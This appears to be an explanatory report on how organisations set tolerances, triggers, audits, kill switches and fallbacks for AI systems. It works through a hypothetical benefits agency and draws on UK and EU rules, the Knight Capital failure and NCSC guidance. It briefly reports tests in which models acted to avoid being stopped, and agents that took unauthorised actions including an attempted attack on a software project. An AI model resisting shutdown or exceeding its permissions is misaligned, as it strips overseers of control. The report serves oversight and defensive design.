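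A year after the deadline, the FCA's *Operational resilience* (2026), published on 27 March, reported good progress. According to a summary by the law firm HFW, *FCA publishes insights and observations on operational resilience a year on*, the regulator praised firms that stated their assumptions and harm thresholds and that combined time limits with other measures. It also approved of using scenario tests and real incidents to adjust tolerances.

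Covington's *UK operational resilience rules* (2026), another law firm's account, reports that some firms did not clearly distinguish harm to consumers from threats to markets. The distinction comes from the rules, under which a firm supervised by both regulators may need two tolerances for one service. When 25 respondents to the PRA's consultation questioned the need for two, the PRA kept the requirement but allowed firms to set both at the same point where appropriate. An AI deployer should also keep different kinds of harm separate, since a delay that an agency can easily manage may be disastrous for a claimant.

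Some firms' maps still focused too much on IT. For an AI system, such a map might detail the servers but omit the people who would take over. Other firms claimed they could recover from every scenario but had not shown sufficient testing, and the FCA questioned whether their boards had enough assurance to approve the claim.

The FCA based these observations on firms' own assessments, so they are better evidence of how well firms explain their tolerances than of how well the tolerances hold up in a crisis. The regulator recognised that many firms would find it hard to stay within tolerance during a severe cyberattack or a major outage at a supplier. These firms had three years to prepare under close supervision, so a public agency that adopts the method voluntarily can expect its first attempt to be rough.

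### Recovery times in EU financial law

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022), known as the Digital Operational Resilience Act or DORA, also covers recovery targets. It has applied since 17 January 2025, according to the legal news site Regulation Tomorrow (2023). Springlex's *Article 12 Backup policies and procedures, restoration and recovery procedures and methods* (2022), an unofficial copy of the text, shows that financial firms must set a recovery time objective and a recovery point objective for each function, considering whether it is critical or important and how its failure could affect the market. In DORA, a function is an activity, such as settling trades, so these objectives apply at a higher level than the targets the benefits agency sets for its database or model.

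Most firms set their own limits on disruption, but *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1774* (2024), which supplements DORA, sets limits for organisations on which the rest of the market depends. Central counterparties, which guarantee trades between buyers and sellers, and central securities depositories, which record who owns securities, must be able to recover their critical functions within two hours. Trading venues must be able to resume trading within about two hours and lose almost no data.

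A fixed maximum recovery time is easier to enforce than a tolerance each firm sets. It suits organisations whose failure would hold up many others on the same day. But recovering within two hours does not guarantee that the necessary work gets done, and central counterparties must also complete their end-of-day procedures and payments on time in all circumstances. A single recovery time for every benefits agency would be harder to justify, because agencies differ in how many caseworkers they have and how long their claimants can wait.

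DORA also requires firms to check the integrity of their data when they recover from an incident. Under the Commission's regulation, they must also plan for scenarios in which the quality of a critical function "deteriorates to an unacceptable level". That could describe an AI system that keeps running but produces wrong results, though the regulation does not define an unacceptable level.

### Why an AI system also needs an error tolerance

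A limit on waiting time does not protect against a system that gives wrong answers quickly. Anthropic's misrouting bug in 2025, for example, would not have counted as a disruption under a tolerance that measured only downtime.

UK regulators recognise part of this problem. The PRA says that continuing a service can do more harm than suspending it, for example when a firm cannot be sure that the underlying data is sound. The FCA's rules list loss of data integrity as a factor to consider when setting a tolerance. A tolerance may use any relevant measure as well as time, so a firm could add a limit on wrong decisions. But the regulators' own examples of additional measures are of other kinds, such as interrupted transactions, types of customer and estimated losses.

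An AI system should have an explicit limit on wrong decisions because a faulty model can repeat one error across thousands of claims. Caseworkers also make mistakes, but 20 of them rarely start making the same mistake at the same time.

An error tolerance covers only wrong decisions beyond the usual number. If 3% of the agency's decisions are usually wrong, or 72 a day, a tolerance of zero errors would keep the system off permanently. If a fault raises the rate to 5%, the system makes 48 more wrong decisions a day. With an illustrative error tolerance of 240, the agency has five days to find the fault and suspend the system. A worse fault that caused wrong decisions on another 20% of claims would use up the same tolerance in half a day.

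The count of additional wrong decisions has to start when the fault begins, even if nobody notices it until later. If the agency's checks take ten days to reveal the smaller fault, the system will have issued 480 additional wrong decisions by then, twice the tolerance. The agency must therefore choose checks fast enough for the tolerance it has set, or admit that it cannot enforce that tolerance. It may also want separate counts for wrong refusals and wrong payments, and a much lower limit for urgent claims, because the consequences differ so much.

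Good manual capacity reduces the harm from delay, which lets the agency set a lower error tolerance. After a two-day suspension in which staff handle urgent claims first, no urgent claim is late and every ordinary claim has waited less than two days. The agency can therefore suspend the system on fairly weak evidence and restart it if the alarm proves false. The payment company in the first section has nobody to check payments by hand, so it has to accept many more wrongly rejected customers before stopping all card payments becomes the lesser harm.

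The two tolerances may conflict. On the tenth day of a suspension, for example, ordinary claims are close to their limit and the engineers may still not have repaired the model. Restarting it would keep the agency within its impact tolerance but cause more wrong refusals. The PRA does not expect its tolerances to force firms into inappropriate actions, and the FCA says firms should generally not stay within a tolerance if doing so would increase the risk of harm to clients. However, the FCA allows a firm to resume a degraded service when the benefits outweigh the harm of keeping it closed. If the fault affects only refusals, the agency might let the system approve claims and leave the rest to its caseworkers.

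### Are these limits just guesses?

These calculations are open to the objection that they rest on invented limits. One respondent told the PRA that tolerances would be hard to set at first because firms had too little data. The FCA later found unexplained variation among tolerances, which gives the objection some support. The PRA replied to the respondent that firms could use qualitative as well as quantitative factors. This is true, but it does not show how much a bad judgement would matter.

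The agency can measure several of its inputs. It can count arrivals and urgent claims from its records and time its caseworkers on real claims. The timing is best done after the system has done most of the work for months, because the caseworkers' skills may have faded by then. The agency can estimate the normal error rate by having experienced staff decide a random sample of claims again. The longest acceptable wait, the definition of an urgent claim and the acceptable number of errors are judgements, though evidence can inform them.

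The table shows how the limits change if the agency decides urgent claims first and some of its inputs turn out differently.

| Change in the example | Urgent claims reach their one-day limit after | Ordinary claims reach their limit after |
|---|---|---|
| No change | Never | 10.6 days |
| Acceptable wait for ordinary claims is 5 days, not 10 | Never | 5.3 days |
| 10 caseworkers available, not 20 | 3 days | 10 days |
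| 3,600 claims arrive each day, not 2,400 | 9 days | 10 days |
| 10 caseworkers and 3,600 claims a day | 1.8 days | 10 days |

The limit for ordinary claims depends far more on the judgement about the acceptable wait than on anything the agency can measure. Halving the acceptable wait halves the limit, whereas losing half the caseworkers shortens the limit by less than a day. The objection is therefore largely correct for these claims, and more precise staffing data would not answer it.

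For urgent claims, by contrast, few people would dispute that someone without food needs a decision within about a day, so the result depends on how many caseworkers turn up and how many claims arrive, both of which can be measured. A surge in claims combined with staff absences is much worse than either alone. A surge by itself leaves the agency nine days, but a surge with half the caseworkers absent leaves it less than two. The FCA's rule that a tolerance must be appropriate at peak demand is therefore especially important for the most vulnerable users.

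The longest wait can also hide the effect of a surge. If the agency took all claims in order, an increase to 3,600 a day would shorten the limit only from 12.5 days to about 11.5. But the backlog at the limit would grow from 24,000 to 36,000. The restarted system would have spare capacity for only 2,400 decisions a day, so clearing the backlog would take 15 days instead of 6.7.

Where a limit rests on judgement, the agency can at least record its reasons. The FCA requires firms to justify each tolerance in writing, to have their governing body approve the record, and to review the tolerance at least once a year. The benefits agency could ask landlords when they start to charge for late rent and ask local charities how soon people without an income come to them for food. After a real suspension, it can compare its estimate with what happened. If claimants started falling into arrears after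 six days, the agency should reduce the acceptable wait from ten days to six, which would cut the longest suspension from 10.6 days to about 6.4.

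## Deciding when to suspend and stopping safely

The benefits agency can set an error tolerance of 240 additional wrong decisions, but its staff can't see the count when a fault begins. They have to infer it from audits, complaints or a jump in refusals, and decide whether the evidence justifies a suspension. They also need to know in advance what a suspension will involve, because switching off the model won't recall letters already in the post or pay anyone whose claim is still pending.

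### Automatic triggers and human judgement

An automatic trigger suspends the system within seconds of a measurement crossing a fixed limit, at any time of day. But it covers only the measurements its designers included, and it cannot distinguish a faulty model from a real change in the claims, such as the change after a large employer closes. An experienced supervisor might recognise the difference if she is on duty and has the figures, but she must also be willing to act.

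*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), a paper on AI in software security, proposes five criteria for deciding how much autonomy to give an AI system: the consequences of an action, its reversibility, its urgency, how easily someone can verify it and how exposed it is to attackers. The same criteria help divide the work of stopping a system between software and people.

Automatic triggers suit trading, where a faulty program can ruin a firm within the hour. Faulty benefits decisions do harm more slowly, so the choice between an automatic trigger and a human decision depends more on how easily the suspension can be reversed. Software can hold back one day's refusals without asking anyone, because staff can easily undo this by posting them the next day. A person should decide whether to stop all decisions, because that is harder to reverse for a claimant who needed money that day. Some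 triggers are unsuitable because attackers could set them off. If 50 complaints in a day suspended the system, 50 people could suspend it by agreeing to complain.

The agency could avoid triggers by having a person approve every decision, but it would need 100 caseworkers and has 20. In *Agents of change*, a speech published by the Bank of England, Breeden (2026) likewise doubts that a person could realistically oversee everything an AI agent does. Ghanem still argues that the last-resort authority to halt should rest with people, because any check inside an automated process may itself be compromised.

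These arguments support letting software make the small, reversible stops and having a named person decide on the larger ones when a trigger prompts her. She can also stop the system when no trigger has fired.

### A trigger for the benefits agency

Suppose the agency has measured its normal error rate as 2%, lower than the 3% assumed when it set its error tolerance. Each day, caseworkers now audit 100 decisions chosen at random. They expect to find two errors on a normal day, but will sometimes find more by chance.

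If each audited decision has the same independent probability p of being wrong, the number of errors X follows a binomial distribution. The probability of finding at least k errors is the sum, for every i from k to 100, of

C(100, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁻ⁱ

where C(100, i) is the number of ways to choose i decisions from 100. With p at 0.02, the caseworkers find six or more errors on about 1.5% of days, so a trigger set at six gives a false alarm about every 65 days. The table compares it with a trigger set at eight.

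| Errors that trigger a suspension | False alarm | Days on which it catches a rise to 5% | Days on which it catches a rise to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 or more | About every 65 days | 38% | 94% |
| 8 or more | About every 1,070 days | 13% | 79% |

For a large fault, the speed of the audit matters more than the threshold. A rise in the error rate from 2% to 10% adds 192 wrong decisions a day. A threshold of eight instead of six lets such a fault run for an extra fifth of a day on average, which adds about 38 wrong decisions, while each day the audit takes adds 192. If audits take four days, the system issues about 12,000 decisions before it stops, counting the day the sample covers and the four days staff spend checking it. About 960 of them are wrong because of the rise, which is four times the agency's tolerance. To stay within its tolerance of 240, the agency would have to suspend the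 system within a day and a quarter of the fault's start.

The threshold matters more for a small fault. A rise to 5% adds 72 wrong decisions a day and uses up the tolerance in just over three days. A trigger at six catches it in 2.6 days on average, and a trigger at eight in 7.8 days. With the higher threshold, wrong decisions would therefore usually exceed the tolerance even if caseworkers finished each audit the same evening.

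This favours a threshold of six errors, but most of the alarms would be false. If a serious fault begins on one day in 500, the agency will see about eight false alarms for each real one. Staff who have investigated several false alarms will probably take the next one less seriously. The agency can therefore draw a second sample of 100 from the same day's decisions after an alarm, and hold refusals while caseworkers check it. A healthy system would produce six or more errors again only 1.5% of the time, so a second alarm would raise the chance that the fault is real from about 11% to nearly 90%. The second sample would wrongly clear a system with a 10% error rate about 6% of the time, but the next day's audit would probably catch it.

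These figures depend on the normal error rate. If it were 3%, a trigger at six would give a false alarm every 12 days, and the agency would soon be tempted to ignore the alarms. Audits also take up caseworkers' time. If checking a claim takes as long as deciding it, each sample of 100 occupies just over four of the 20 caseworkers for a day. During a second audit, the other caseworkers could decide about 380 claims, barely more than the 360 urgent ones that arrive.

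### Faster signals and better auditors

Some measurements give an earlier but less certain warning. Suppose the agency normally refuses 30% of claims and the fault turns another 8% of decisions into wrongful refusals. By midday, after 1,200 decisions, the agency would see about 456 refusals instead of the expected 360. Chance alone rarely moves that number by more than 30 or so. A change in who is claiming could also cause the jump, so it doesn't establish that the refusals are wrong, but it is a good enough reason to stop posting refusals for the afternoon while someone looks into it.

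An audit also depends on the auditor noticing errors. An agency short of caseworkers might give the job to a second AI model, which could struggle with the same claims as the first. Ghanem sets out the mathematics for software, and it applies equally to benefits. Let b be the probability that the system decides a particular claim wrongly, and t the probability that the auditor would miss the error. If the two are independent for any given claim, the share of all decisions that are wrong and pass the audit is

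E[b] × E[t] + Cov(b, t)

where E is the average over all claims. The product is the share the agency would expect if the two failures were unrelated. The covariance is positive when the same claims are hard for both.

Suppose a fault has raised the system's error rate to 10%, and the auditor misses 20% of errors planted at random. If their failures are unrelated, 2% of decisions are wrong and pass, and the audit finds an average of eight errors per 100 decisions audited. Suppose instead that a fifth of claims are difficult. On these, the system gets 40% wrong and the auditor misses 60% of the errors. On the rest, the system gets 2.5% wrong and the auditor misses 10%. The averages are still 10% and 20%, but 5% of decisions are now wrong and pass. The audit finds an average of five errors per 100, so a trigger set at six errors fires on 38% of days instead of 82%.

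Buying the second model from another company may not solve this, because models from different vendors often learn from overlapping data. Ghanem acknowledges that nobody has directly measured shared failures across all the security roles the paper discusses, though related measurements support this concern. Caseworkers can also lose their independence if they see the system's decision before forming their own view. The agency should give auditors the claim without the decision, and occasionally plant known errors to see how many they find.

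### Who can order a stop

A manager who is accountable for the number of claims decided has reasons to hesitate before suspending the system. Suspension creates a queue that same afternoon, and her superiors ask about it. If she leaves the system running, wrongly refused claimants appeal weeks later, and their appeals may never be traced to her choice. She also knows that most alarms have been false, so waiting for more evidence will usually look sensible.

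The agency can reduce this pressure by giving equal authority to someone whose performance it doesn't measure by output, such as the head of audit, and either of them should be able to order a stop alone. It can also change the default so that refusals stay on hold after an alarm unless the manager records her reasons for releasing them. Finally, it can plan for the trigger at six to produce about four false alarms a year, and treat them as an expected result of the trigger rather than as mistakes by whoever acted on them.

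The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has published advice on this kind of responsibility for AI agents, which carry out a series of actions with little supervision. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* dates the advice to 20 August 2026 and reports that formal guidance will eventually replace it. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* reports that, for higher-risk uses, the NCSC recommends making named people or groups responsible for what an agent does and having someone monitor it in real time. The NCSC also suggests that organisations may want to run agents only in office hours at first, adding nights and weekends once the controls have proved effective.

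Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI* quotes Harshil Parikh of the software company Checkmarx, who argues that someone must be able to stop an agent "immediately, without a meeting" and asks who would do so at 2am. Checkmarx builds agents with such controls, so Parikh has an interest in the answer, but the question is fair, and an organisation can test itself by telephoning the responsible person at that hour. Few claimants need a decision in the middle of the night, so the benefits agency can let its system decide claims only when someone with authority to stop it is at work. The payment company needs its fraud filter overnight because people buy things at 2am, so it would have to pay for a night shift or rely more on automatic triggers.

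Whoever has the authority to suspend the system also needs information and a procedure. A night supervisor who can see only whether the server is running will not know that refusals have doubled. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, earlier NCSC guidance called for incident plans that cover failures, misuse and loss of control of agents. The agency's plan could fit on one page, listing the trigger for suspension, the names and telephone numbers of the people to contact, the steps for holding refusals and where urgent claims go next.

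### How Knight Capital lost $460 million in 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, a faulty order router at the US broker Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders to the stock market while staff tried to find the cause. The router was conventional software, not AI. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the failure. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

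The router, called SMARS, divided customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. In late July, a technician installing new code missed one of its eight servers. That server still held an old function, Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the setting that had once switched on Power Peg, so orders meant for the new function activated the old one on that server. Power Peg originally stopped once it had filled a customer's order, but a change in 2005 disabled that check, and Knight did not retest the function. Power Peg therefore kept buying and selling shares after customers' orders were filled.

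Staff could have found the problem before the market opened at 9:30. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent them 97 emails that named the router and described the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. In the 45 minutes after the market opened, the router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades.

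Senior staff noticed almost immediately that a large position was building up in one account. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. The monitoring tool raised no automatic alerts about the firm's exposure, so someone had to watch it. That person also had to remember the limits because the tool didn't display them, and its figures became inaccurate as trading volume rose. By the time the orders stopped, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold short about $3.15 billion more.

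The technology team tried to repair the router while it was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, and further orders then activated the old Power Peg code on those servers too. Going back to the earlier version made the problem worse, though it probably seemed the cautious choice. That version was safe only as long as nobody used the setting that activated Power Peg, and customers' orders were now arriving with that setting switched on.

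If the team had disconnected the router first, they could have looked for the fault without adding to the losses. The SEC found that Knight's technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. Knight had no such guidance, no procedure for halting the router when it behaved abnormally, and no adequate check comparing the orders leaving the router with those coming in. Knight was capable of setting up automatic shutdowns, since it already had them for some strategies in one of its trading groups.

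Knight had also had an earlier warning. After a disaster recovery test in October 2011, one of its trading desks mistakenly kept using the test data when the market opened, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed the system involved and added an item to a checklist, but did not consider whether it could stop erroneous orders from any system, whatever the cause. A trigger based on a system's output is therefore more useful than one based on a list of known faults. The benefits agency could hold its outgoing post whenever the system issues more decisions than it has received claims, without having to predict the cause.

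### What US trading rules require

Knight had breached the SEC's market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, which already required most of these controls. The rule applies to brokers with direct access to exchanges. They must have controls reasonably designed to prevent orders that would exceed pre-set credit or capital limits, as well as erroneous orders, including duplicates and those outside set limits on price or size. In effect, the rule requires an automatic trigger that acts before an order reaches the market. It also requires brokers to review their controls at least once a year, and the chief executive to certify them.

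Knight's chief executive signed a certificate five months before the failure, but it did not prevent it. The certificate mentioned "processes" to comply with the rule without stating that the controls complied. This was a drafting error, and he believed he was certifying compliance. The reviews behind the certificate were a more serious weakness. In them, Knight had mostly listed its controls and checked that they worked, without considering what would happen if the router itself malfunctioned. A benefits agency could make the same mistake by confirming each year that its stop button works without asking whether anyone would know when to press it.

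The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty in its first enforcement action under the rule. The penalty was small compared with the trading loss, which pushed Knight to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). A trading firm bears much of the loss from its own faulty system, so it has a strong reason to stop it. Wrong refusals harm claimants far more than they harm the agency, at least at first, so the agency has a greater need for rules that require someone to act.

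### How much to stop

A suspension can cover one type of case, one kind of action, all of the model's decisions or the entire service. The agency can sustain a narrower suspension for longer. The table assumes that people with redundancy payments make 10% of claims, that the agency normally refuses 30% of all claims and that 15% of claims in each group are urgent. Caseworkers decide urgent claims first, and the acceptable waits remain one day for urgent claims and ten days for others.

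| What the agency stops | Claims left for caseworkers each day | Urgent claims reach their limit after | Ordinary claims reach their limit after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions on claims with redundancy payments | 240 | Never | Never |
| Refusals | 720 | Never | 25.5 days |
| All decisions by the model | 2,400 | Never | 10.6 days |
| The whole service, including caseworkers | None, because nobody decides | 1 day | 10 days |

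If the fault raises refusals to 38% of claims, caseworkers receive 912 refusals a day and the limit for refusals falls from 25.5 days to about 18. That is still much longer than the limit for stopping the model completely. The agency would have reason to stop the whole service only if it could not trust something the caseworkers also need, such as the case database.

Suspending the system for one type of claim leaves nobody waiting too long, but it works only if the agency knows where the fault is, and at the start of an incident it usually won't. If staff notice wrong refusals among people with redundancy payments, the same fault may also affect self-employed people, whose claims nobody has checked yet. Because the agency has a manual reserve, it can begin with a broad stop, audit each type of claim and return the sound ones to the system. An organisation without a reserve is under pressure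 to start with the narrowest stop and widen it if the harm continues.

The agency also has to build in a way to make a narrow stop before it needs one. If the model sends approvals and refusals straight to the printer, nobody can stop only the refusals. The agency needs a point between the decision and the letter where it can divert refusals, and separate settings for the main types of claim.

### Cutting off access

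Turner reports that the NCSC advises organisations to ensure they can always "pull the plug" on an agent immediately. Stopping the agent's process may not end its ability to act, so organisations should also have controls that quickly restrict its network access and break its connection to the model, which often runs on another company's computers.

Each measure covers a gap left by the others. If staff stop the agent's process, a scheduling program may restart it a minute later. Cutting the connection to the model prevents the agent from working out its next step, but a script it started earlier can carry on without the model. Blocking the network stops that script from reaching other organisations' systems, but the script can still change files on its own machine. In tests, some models have acted to avoid being stopped, which is another reason to keep these controls out of an agent's reach.

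Credentials are the passwords, digital keys and logged-in sessions that give a program access to other systems. The NCSC recommends giving each agent its own identity, with only the permissions its task requires, and making its credentials expire as soon as is practical. If staff overlook a copy of the program, it can keep using any credential they haven't cancelled until that credential expires, which could be within ten minutes or as long as a year.

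Giving the model its own account also protects the fallback. If the benefits agency's model and its 20 caseworkers connect to the case database through the same account, an engineer who cancels that account to stop the model from recording decisions also locks out the caseworkers just when they have to take over. With separate accounts, she can remove the model's permission to record decisions without affecting the caseworkers' access. She should also preserve the logs, which the NCSC advises making unalterable where possible, because the agency will need them to find out which claims the system decided wrongly.

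The NCSC had recent events in mind when it gave this advice. CIR Magazine's *NCSC* reports that a government-backed assessment in July 2026 recorded 19 instances, across ten evaluation runs, in which agents took autonomous actions involving real people or organisations. The most serious was a failed attack on an open-source software project, and the researchers found no evidence that it caused harm. A model that can only approve or refuse a claim has far fewer ways to cause harm, so removing its access to the database and the printer may be enough.

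### Instructions already on their way

By the time an organisation stops a system, other systems may already be acting on its instructions. Knight's losses came from trades that had gone through before the router stopped. At the benefits agency, a refusal might already have gone to the printer, and the housing office might have been notified that the claimant no longer qualifies for help with rent. If a claim was approved, the bank might already have an instruction to pay it the next morning.

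The agency should list every system and organisation that receives the model's decisions, with the method and deadline for cancelling or holding an instruction at each. If the printer collects letters at 4pm, a supervisor who orders a stop at 3:30 can still hold back that day's refusals if she knows whom to ring. She should also look for queues that will resend the same instructions when the system restarts, like the one that kept returning the faulty flight plan to the air traffic software.

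The agency should not cancel every payment in the bank's queue, because most are correct and some are for people who have no other money. If the fault causes wrong refusals, the agency should let the payments through. If it causes wrong approvals, the choice is harder, because an agency that lets all the payments through will later have to recover money from people who may have spent it on rent. It could let urgent payments through and have caseworkers check the largest of the others.

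It is easier to hold an instruction before it is sent than to recall it afterwards. In a statement on the incidents with AI agents, the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, warned that "relying on detection alone after the fact of an incident will not be enough". A daily audit does only that if the letters have already gone out. If the caseworkers can finish each audit by the end of the following day, the agency could hold the audited day's refusals until the result arrives. On 94% of days, it would then detect a rise to a 10% error rate before posting any of those refusals.

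This delays the letter by a day for everyone whose claim the system refuses, including those it refuses correctly. Urgent claims can't wait that long, so caseworkers would have to decide the 108 or so urgent refusals each day themselves, which would take between four and five people. Together with the audit, this work would occupy nearly nine of the 20 caseworkers on an ordinary day, and it would also keep them in practice.

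### Choosing the safe state

In the benefits agency's safe state, payments to existing claimants continue, the printer holds refusals, and new claims go to the caseworkers, urgent ones first. In other services, people may not notice that a system is off. If a hospital turns off a program that warns nurses when a patient is deteriorating, the nurses hear nothing, which on an ordinary day means that the patient is stable. To stop the program safely, the hospital has to tell every ward that the warnings have ended and return to regular checks by hand.

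A trading firm that stops new orders still holds the positions it has already taken. These may lose money while the order router is off, so someone needs another way to reduce them. A lender that suspends its credit model should still pay out loans that customers have accepted, since a family may be completing a house purchase that afternoon. In both cases, the organisation has to be able to stop new business and still finish what is under way.

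Knight's experience shows the risk of using an earlier version of the system as the safe state without testing it first. The older model may require data in a format the agency no longer uses, or apply outdated benefit rates. A queue is safer than an untested version as long as the wait stays within the impact tolerance, because the agency can still decide a waiting claim correctly.

### Stopping a whole market

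A firm's own triggers cannot always protect a market where many firms use similar AI systems. Breeden warns that AI agents might respond similarly to the same events, making prices swing more violently under stress. Each firm could stay within its own limits while the firms' combined selling drove prices down. For now, evidence suggests trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, though Breeden thinks this could change quickly.

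Breeden asks whether markets need guardrails "analogous to circuit breakers or kill switches", which would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a collapse. The Bank of England had not decided to introduce them when she spoke in June 2026. Together with the German central bank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements, it was experimenting with simulations to find out which features of AI agents could lead them to act as a herd. Breeden suggests that this work could also explore such guardrails.

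A market-wide trading halt would be easier to justify if regulators could tell that AI models were causing prices to fall, but finding this out could take longer than the fall itself. A halt would also stop traders who had no part in causing the fall, such as a pension fund that needs to sell shares to pay its members. Suspending only the AI agents would avoid this, provided that exchanges could identify their orders. But if those agents did most of the buying, removing them could leave sellers with no buyers and deepen the fall. Simulations can help compare these options, though their results will depend on how closely the simulated agents resemble the ones that firms actually use.

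### When stopping causes harm

The benefits agency faces the same problem on a smaller scale, since suspending its system delays thousands of people to protect a few hundred. Measures meant to protect a system can also bring it down. Breeden cites the faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that caused widespread disruption in 2024. ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*, which discusses using AI agents to defend computer networks, reports a warning from Dave Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC, that automated defences risk breaking things. The NCSC recommends identifying the lowest-risk actions and automating those. An automatic trigger should meet the same standard, because it too acts without a person's approval.

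The agency can roughly compare the harm from delays with the harm from wrong decisions. On the first day without the model, 1,920 claims go undecided. If the model has a 10% error rate, leaving it on for that day would cause 192 additional wrong decisions. When the agency is certain of the fault, suspending the model is better if one wrong decision does more harm than ten short delays. A wrongful refusal that takes weeks to overturn almost certainly does more harm than that.

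After a single alarm, however, the chance of a real fault is only about one in nine. A full suspension would then prevent about 21 wrong decisions on average, so it is worthwhile only if one wrong decision does more harm than about 90 delays. Some wrongful refusals are that serious, but many are not. If a second sample confirms the alarm, the threshold falls to about 11 delays. The agency can therefore reasonably hold only refusals after the first alarm and suspend the model after the second. Holding a correct refusal for a day also does less harm than delaying an approval, because the agency doesn't owe that claimant money.

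Delays do more harm the longer a suspension lasts, so the person with authority to stop the system should review every day whether keeping it off is still the cautious choice.

The objection is much stronger for the payment company, which cannot stop its fraud filter without stopping every card payment. A more sensitive trigger would only prompt someone to make a stop that nobody could justify. The company first needs another way to handle payments, perhaps fixed rules that let small ones through and refer large ones to analysts. By contrast, disconnecting Knight's router would have inconvenienced customers for a morning, since it handled about 1% of trading in US listed shares and they could presumably have sent their orders through other brokers. Leaving it connected cost the firm an average of about $10 million a minute.

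## Keeping a fallback that can take over

After the benefits agency suspends its model, 2,400 new claims still arrive every working day. The fallback has to decide these claims or hold them safely under the same conditions that stopped the model. Most organisations will need a combination of fallbacks.

### Comparing the fallbacks

The table compares the options for the agency. Its figures are illustrative, like the rest of the example.

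| Fallback | Daily capacity | Start-up time | Quality | Cost | Failures it may share with the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | 480 claims | Hours, if accounts and lists are ready | Good on unusual claims, but declines without practice | Salaries all year | Loss of the case database or office |
| Fixed rules | About 1,200 simple claims | Minutes, if already installed | Consistent, but blind to unusual circumstances | Low, plus updates when benefit rules change | Loss of the database; wrong or missing records |
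| Earlier model | Up to 6,000 claims | Minutes to hours, if installed and tested | Known from past use, but may be out of date | Servers and regular retesting | Same supplier, servers and data; older faults; changed claims |
| Second supplier | Up to 6,000 claims, if the contract reserves it | Minutes if connected, otherwise weeks or months | Uncertain until tested on the agency's claims | Fees for a service it rarely uses | Same cloud company or underlying model; changed claims |
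| Queue | Stores every claim, decides none | Immediate | No wrong decisions, but growing delay | Low for the agency, high for claimants | Loss of the system that receives claims |

An earlier model can handle the full volume at once. It helps if the fault came with the latest release, but probably not if a large employer has closed and the claims have changed, because the older model was trained on even older claims. A second supplier offers more independence, particularly if the first goes out of business, but both may rent computers from the same cloud company. The agency could send the second supplier 120 claims a day, 5% of the total, to keep the connection working and check its decisions, though this would not show whether the supplier could take all 2,400 the next morning.

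Fixed rules are most useful when combined with people. Suppose the agency writes a rule that approves a claim when tax records show no recent income and the claimant passes an identity check, and that half of urgent and half of ordinary claims qualify. Caseworkers then receive 1,200 claims a day, 180 of them urgent. They can decide all the urgent claims and 300 of the other 1,020, so the wait for ordinary claims reaches the ten-day limit after about 14 days instead of 10.6. The rule should only approve claims, because if the tax records were wrong, a rule that also refused claims would repeat the error thousands of times, as a faulty model would.

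A queue works for as long as people can wait, which is ten days for an ordinary benefits claim but about a second for a card payment. For each failure it plans for, the agency needs at least one fallback that would still work. Losing the case database, for example, disables every fallback in the table except a queue that stores its claims elsewhere.

### What caseworkers need to take over

Twenty caseworkers can decide 480 claims only if they have a current list of the undecided claims, with contact details, supporting documents and a mark on the urgent ones. If the agency copies this list to a separate computer only at night and the database fails at four in the afternoon, most of that day's claims will be missing from the copy.

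They also need access that doesn't pass through the model. If their screens open a claim only after the model has scored it, suspending the model locks them out. They need enough working screens too, as staff at Swanwick did when they had to type in flight plans by hand.

The legal authority to make decisions is easier to overlook. A caseworker who has spent two years auditing the model's decisions may no longer be authorized to make them. If a manager has to countersign every urgent decision and spends three minutes on each, the day's 360 urgent claims will take her 18 hours. The agency should settle beforehand who may decide what, and whether the law allows it to pay claimants an advance while they wait.

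Written procedures should cover working without the model as well as using it normally. The most detailed official advice on this is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which the US cybersecurity agency CISA published on 3 December 2025 with other US agencies and partners in six other countries. Operational technology means computer systems that monitor or control physical equipment, such as pumps in a water plant. The guidance is voluntary and advises operators to write clear procedures for normal operations, interventions and incidents, so that people know their roles.

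The guidance also recommends failsafes that return a process to conventional automation or manual control, with thresholds for using them when the AI's output becomes unsafe or too poor. Operators should add ways to bypass or replace the AI to their existing safety and incident plans, because installing it creates new ways for the whole plant to fail. They should also list every component that relies on the AI and record a "known good state", so that they can tell when to restore from a backup. A benefits agency that made such a list might discover that its letter-printing software takes claimants' addresses from the model's output, so if the model were suspended, caseworkers could still decide claims but could not send out the decisions.

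### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. The outage began at 1:09 pm and peaked about two hours later, affecting about 130,000 customers, according to Smart Cities Dive. Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, had hundreds of driverless cars on the streets.

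In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates passenger transport, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request to a remote assistance team to confirm that it is safe to proceed. They then wait for an answer, which usually comes promptly. The remote staff advise the car but don't drive it, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*.

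This arrangement worked for several hours. At about 3 pm, Waymo began calling cars back to their depot because its own facilities had also lost power. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose far above their usual volume and answers slowed. Some cars waited at dark junctions, adding to the congestion. At about 5:55 pm, Waymo suspended its service and began parking its cars or returning them to the depot. Service resumed the next day, except where the power was still off.

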